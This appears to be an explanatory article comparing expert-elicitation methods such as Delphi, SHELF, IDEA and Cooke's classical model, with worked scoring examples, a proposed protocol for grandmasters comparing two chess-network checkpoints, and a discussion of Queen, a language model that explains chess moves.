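In the Delphi method, each expert gives a private estimate. An organiser sends everyone a summary and asks for revised estimates, repeats this for one or more rounds, and then combines the results mathematically, as *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* explains. The experts needn't meet and usually don't know who gave which estimate, so a famous expert can't dominate. But they can see what the majority thinks, and may move towards that view without having learned anything.

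*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes how the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, combines experts' judgments in a meeting. The experts practise giving probabilities, then disclose their interests and the evidence they are using. Each one privately gives a lowest and highest plausible value, a median and two quartiles, and the organiser fits a probability distribution to these numbers. The group then compares the distributions and discusses why they differ. Finally, it agrees on a distribution for what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, and checks that it accepts what that distribution implies. Asking about an imaginary observer lets the experts agree on an answer without giving up their own opinions.

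The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also includes a discussion but doesn't require agreement. Experts first study the question and answer it privately. They then see one another's answers and discuss them, mainly to share evidence and make sure they all understand the question the same way. Finally, they give a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, which used IDEA to estimate how well African wildlife survives under different land uses, began with an online briefing where experts could question the categories before estimating anything.

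*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* kept the scores anonymous in both rounds to reduce peer pressure. The method is still spreading. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces it to researchers planning trials for rare diseases.

### Cooke's model: a small example

Unlike these three methods, Roger Cooke's classical model requires the organiser to find out which experts are accurate. It uses seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low value, a median and a high value. The true answer should have a 5 per cent chance of falling below the low value and a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the high one. The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert judges uncertainty well, these ranges should contain 5, 45, 45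 and 5 per cent of the true answers across the seed questions.

Suppose two grandmasters, A and B, look at four chess positions. For each position, they estimate how many points White will score in 100 games that a strong engine plays from it.

| Position | A's low, median and high values | B's low, median and high values | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 50, 70 | 50, 55, 60 | 47 |
| 2 | 40, 60, 80 | 52, 57, 62 | 66 |
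| 3 | 20, 40, 60 | 30, 35, 40 | 34 |
| 4 | 45, 65, 85 | 60, 65, 70 | 68 |

The true answer is always inside A's interval, but B's narrower intervals miss it twice. Let *N* be the number of seed questions, *s*ₖ the share of true answers in bin *k*, and *p*ₖ the share that should be there. The calibration score, as Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, defines it, is

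$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 > 2N\sum_k s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}\right)$$

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A has half the true answers in each middle bin, so the sum is ln(0.5/0.45), or 0.105. Multiplying by 2*N*, which is 8, gives 0.84, and *C* is also 0.84. B has a quarter of the answers in each bin, which gives 4.09 and a *C* of 0.25.

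The information score rewards narrow intervals. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that includes every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10 per cent at each end. If bin *k* covers a fraction *r*ₖ of that range, the information in the expert's answer is

$$I = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

and the expert's overall score is the average over all the questions. Every range in this example is 48 points wide. A's middle bins cover 20 points each and the outer ones 4, so *I* is only 0.018. B's average is 1.11.

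An expert's weight is proportional to *C* times *I*, and the analyst can exclude experts whose *C* falls below a cut-off. Without a cut-off, B gets 95 per cent of the weight despite missing half of the answers, partly because the model measures A's wide intervals against a range that those same intervals set. If the analyst used the full scale from 0 to 100 instead, A and B would get about equal weight.

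Four questions are also too few to show that B is overconfident. If 16 questions had produced the same proportions, the calibration scores would have been 0.34 for A and 0.001 for B, and A would have received 85 per cent of the weight. The chi-squared formula is unreliable with only four questions. It gave B a calibration score of 0.25, although a perfectly calibrated expert has only a 5 per cent chance of missing two or more answers out of four.

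### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 49 studies with 530 experts. They calculated performance weights from about 80 per cent of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had the better average score in 42 of the 49 studies because they produced narrower distributions, which made up for slightly worse calibration (an average of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights).

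Performance weights should be tested on questions that were not used to set them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 expert judgment studies. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of them when the same questions were used to set and test the weights, but in only 26 when different questions were used.

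The case for measuring experts' accuracy is strong. About three-quarters of the 530 experts gave intervals that a statistical test would reject as badly calibrated at the 5 per cent level. Chance alone didn't explain the differences between experts either. Cooke and colleagues created artificial panels by randomly redistributing each panel's answers among its members. The real panel's average calibration exceeded that of 95 per cent of its artificial panels in 20 studies, compared with the two or three or so expected if no expert were consistently better than another.

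But most of the improvement in single best estimates came from something simpler than weighting. Researchers often just average the experts' medians. In these studies, the errors of that average were typically 1.46 times as large as those from combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as those from combining them with performance weights. Combining whole distributions therefore reduced the error by 32 per cent with equal weights and 39 per cent with performance weights. (The article calls these reductions of 46 and 65 per cent, but those figures describe how much larger the other errors were.)

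Critics object that the test favours Cooke's model. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that early comparisons scored the combined forecasts using the same formula, calibration times information, and the same questions that had set the weights. The two later studies, both co-written by Cooke, used different questions for scoring but kept the formula.

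Tests by other researchers gave mixed results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis and none in a larger one. These researchers left out one seed question at a time and tested the weights on it. Colson and Cooke reply that this method puts performance weights at a disadvantage, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the test on that question.

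Asking enough seed questions is harder. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, while most studies ask each expert for about ten. The questions may also overlap. If 20 chess positions all come from the same opening, one misunderstanding of that opening can make an expert get most of them wrong. Calleo shows that such dependence makes good experts look badly calibrated. In three studies with related questions, 18 to 21 seed questions contained as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

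Williams and colleagues compared SHELF, Cooke's model and equal weights in planning a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. A single exercise can't establish a general ranking, but this one gives no reason to think Cooke's performance weights are essential. They also take more work, because somebody has to find good seed questions and understand the statistics. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call Cooke's model "fairly demanding". For a small panel of chess experts, equal weights are the safer default. Seed questions can still show whether the panel as a whole is overconfident.

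### Turning "it understands king safety" into a prediction

All of these methods need a question with a definite answer. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* distinguishes asking for the probability of an event from asking for the value of a quantity. A commentator who says "it understands king safety" has given neither a probability nor a value, so the researcher has to ask what the network will do if the remark is right.

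Suppose a grandmaster compares two checkpoints, X and Y, and says that Y understands king safety better. When asked where the difference would show, the grandmaster says that X overlooks dangers to an exposed king but is closer to Y in quiet positions. The researcher can turn this into a prediction about 4,000 new positions, half with an exposed king and half quiet. Each checkpoint chooses a move in every position, and a strong, unrelated engine judges whether the move is sound. The prediction is that Y's lead over X in the percentage of sound moves will be at least five points larger in the exposed-king positions than in the quiet ones. The grandmaster gives this an 80 per cent chance.

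The quiet positions serve as a control, because a stronger checkpoint will probably do better everywhere. Suppose X plays a sound move in 60 per cent of the exposed positions and 70 per cent of the quiet ones, while Y does so in 78 and 80 per cent. Y's lead is 18 points in the exposed positions and 10 in the quiet ones, which matches the prediction. With 2,000 positions of each type, the eight-point difference between those leads has a standard error of about two points. With only 100 of each, the standard error would be about nine, too large for the test to be of much use. Using thousands of positions takes only computer time, because no expert has to look at them.

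A simple way to score the prediction is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The grandmaster scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong, while someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. Experts get the best average score by stating the probability they believe, so they gain nothing by sounding more certain than they are.

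Experts will describe different things, so there may be no common estimate to average at first. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* solved this problem by having participants propose issues and then score everyone's. Chess researchers could likewise collect all the predictions, remove the names and ask each expert to assign a probability to each prediction. If another grandmaster thinks Y's real advantage is mobility, the list should also include a prediction about positions where both kings are safe but one side's pieces are cramped. The results could favour one explanation over the other.

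Some evidence that structured groups can make such predictions comes from *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, which reports that groups using IDEA accurately predicted which research findings other scientists could replicate. Reviewers usually write an open-ended assessment of a paper's strengths and weaknesses, much as commentators do with a game. When they predict whether the finding will replicate, their judgment can turn out to be wrong.

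### A protocol for comparing two checkpoints

A study of two checkpoints could combine these ideas by having five grandmasters each read six packets of ten games. The two checkpoints play each other in four of the packets, and a checkpoint plays a copy of itself in the other two. The times in the table are rough estimates, based on five minutes a game and ten minutes to explain each packet.

| Step | Error it guards against | Time per expert |
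|---|---|---|
| Practice session | Misunderstanding the task | 30 minutes |
| Twenty positions with known answers | Mistaking confidence for accuracy | 1 hour |
| Four packets of games between the checkpoints | Generalising from a few games | 4 hours |
| Two packets with identical checkpoints | Describing differences that don't exist | 2 hours |
| Hidden, randomly ordered labels | Judging by reputation | None |
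| Thinking aloud before explaining | Reasons supplied afterwards | Included in the reading |
| Private predictions before discussion | Copying other experts | 30 minutes |
| Discussion and second private estimates | Overlooking evidence that others noticed | 2 hours |
| Sealed predictions | Changing a claim to fit the results | None |
| Fresh games and positions | Claims that fit only the games already read | None |
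| Tests on the network | Correct predictions made for the wrong reason | None |

The procedure takes about ten hours per expert, or 50 hours for the panel. Researchers also spend time on the steps that don't involve the experts, especially the tests on the network.

The checkpoints are labelled X and Y, and the researcher assigns the letters at random in each packet. Kramnik, by contrast, probably knew which checkpoint had trained longer. Changing the letters also tests consistency. An expert who credits the same checkpoint with better king safety each time, whatever its letter, may have recognised something real. But an expert who guessed would credit the same checkpoint in all four packets one time in eight, so the evidence is stronger when several experts, working independently, are consistent.

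The researcher also needs to hide each game's result from the experts, since experts praise the winner's moves. One way is to cut off each game while the outcome is still uncertain, but this removes the end of a failed attack, which may be the best evidence that a checkpoint misjudges attacks. Experts could record one judgment of the shortened game and another after seeing the rest.

The researcher tells the experts that some packets contain the same player twice, but not how many. If they describe a clear difference in four of the ten readings of these packets, their descriptions of the real checkpoints deserve much less trust. Ten readings give only a rough error rate, with a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, but they can still reveal a serious problem.

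The positions with known answers should come from different openings and types of endgame, so that one misunderstanding doesn't affect them all. These positions test only verdicts, and an expert who is good at verdicts may be bad at attributions. To test attributions, researchers could create a difference themselves and ask experts what has changed. For instance, they could train one copy of a checkpoint further on endgames alone. Jabbour and colleagues used the same idea when they tested clinicians with models they had deliberately biased. Each extra packet of this kind would take about an hour.

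Experts think aloud while they read and explain their conclusions only at the end of each packet, because explaining can change the judgment. They then write their predictions privately. Next they compare evidence in a discussion that follows the IDEA protocol, but they don't have to agree. The researcher averages the predictions they make after the discussion and keeps the first ones to see whether the discussion made the group more accurate or only more uniform.

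Before running any tests, the researcher should give someone outside the team a dated copy of the predictions, including how positions will be chosen, which engine will judge the moves and what result would count as success. Otherwise the researcher could turn a failed prediction about "exposed kings" into a successful one by narrowing the set of positions afterward. If the experts' claim is about AlphaZero's training in general, not just these two checkpoints, the new games should include some from a second training run.

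If Y does turn out to be much better when a king is exposed, the researcher can suppress the activity in Y that represents king safety and see whether that advantage shrinks. Almost any interference may weaken play, so the researcher can compare the result with the effect of suppressing a randomly chosen pattern of the same size. The experts should also put a probability on the outcome of this test.

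Leading grandmasters may not be willing to give ten hours. In the second MYCIN study, some evaluators took more than a year to return their forms, even though they received a small payment. *The Problem of Evaluation* recommends asking about only the two or three most important issues and making the answers easy to record. If the chess protocol has to be shorter, the discussion is the best thing to cut, because researchers can average the first private estimates instead. The identical checkpoints should stay, because they are the only part of the protocol that shows how often the experts see differences that aren't there.

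### Could a language model supplement the commentators?

A language model that can put a chess network's knowledge into words could comment on thousands of games without the scheduling that human experts require. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built one called Queen, described in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. They connected a small language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, so that the language model could use the network's internal activity while writing.

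They trained this connection on questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a square. The language model then learned to write explanations from about 8,400 examples by GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. In each of seven further rounds, it analysed the positions after its three most promising moves. Another language model merged these analyses into an explanation of the original position, and Queen trained on that explanation. Queen's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale.

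Queen's moves are better than its explanations. In 1,000 positions from human games, its first move avoided a serious mistake 97 per cent of the time, but only 67 per cent of its complete lines did. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the explanations from 1 to 5, giving them 4.45 for fluency but only 2.76 for using chess concepts correctly, where a 3 already means serious errors. In an example printed in the paper, the explanation describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. A reader who trusted the fluent writing could easily miss the error.

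The researchers did not report asking chess experts to judge the explanations. The model that graded them had also written Queen's first training examples and was one of the models being compared. It gave its own explanations the highest score for concepts, 3.61. That score may be fair, since the grader was given Stockfish's analysis of each position, but a blind test with strong players would be more convincing.

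It is also unclear whose reasoning Queen describes. Bhaskar and colleagues examined 1,000 positions where at least five moves were nearly equal, and Queen chose a different move from Leela's in 538 of them. They take this as evidence that Queen doesn't simply copy Leela's choice and then justify it. But because the two often choose differently, Queen's text can't explain why Leela chose a move. Queen might still pick its own move first and find reasons afterwards, as people sometimes do. Researchers could test this by changing the activity that represents king safety and checking whether Queen's move and its stated reasons change together.

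Queen is also unlikely to name a concept that people have no word for. It learned to explain chess from another model's writing, and Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that their later training can't teach it to describe patterns it hasn't seen described.

For now, such a model would be most useful for generating predictions. It could read thousands of games between two checkpoints and add the differences it finds to the experts' anonymous list, and researchers would test its suggestions in the same way as the experts'. Running several copies wouldn't provide independent opinions, because AI judges tend to make the same errors. Researchers would also need to give the model games between identical checkpoints and count how often it still describes a difference.
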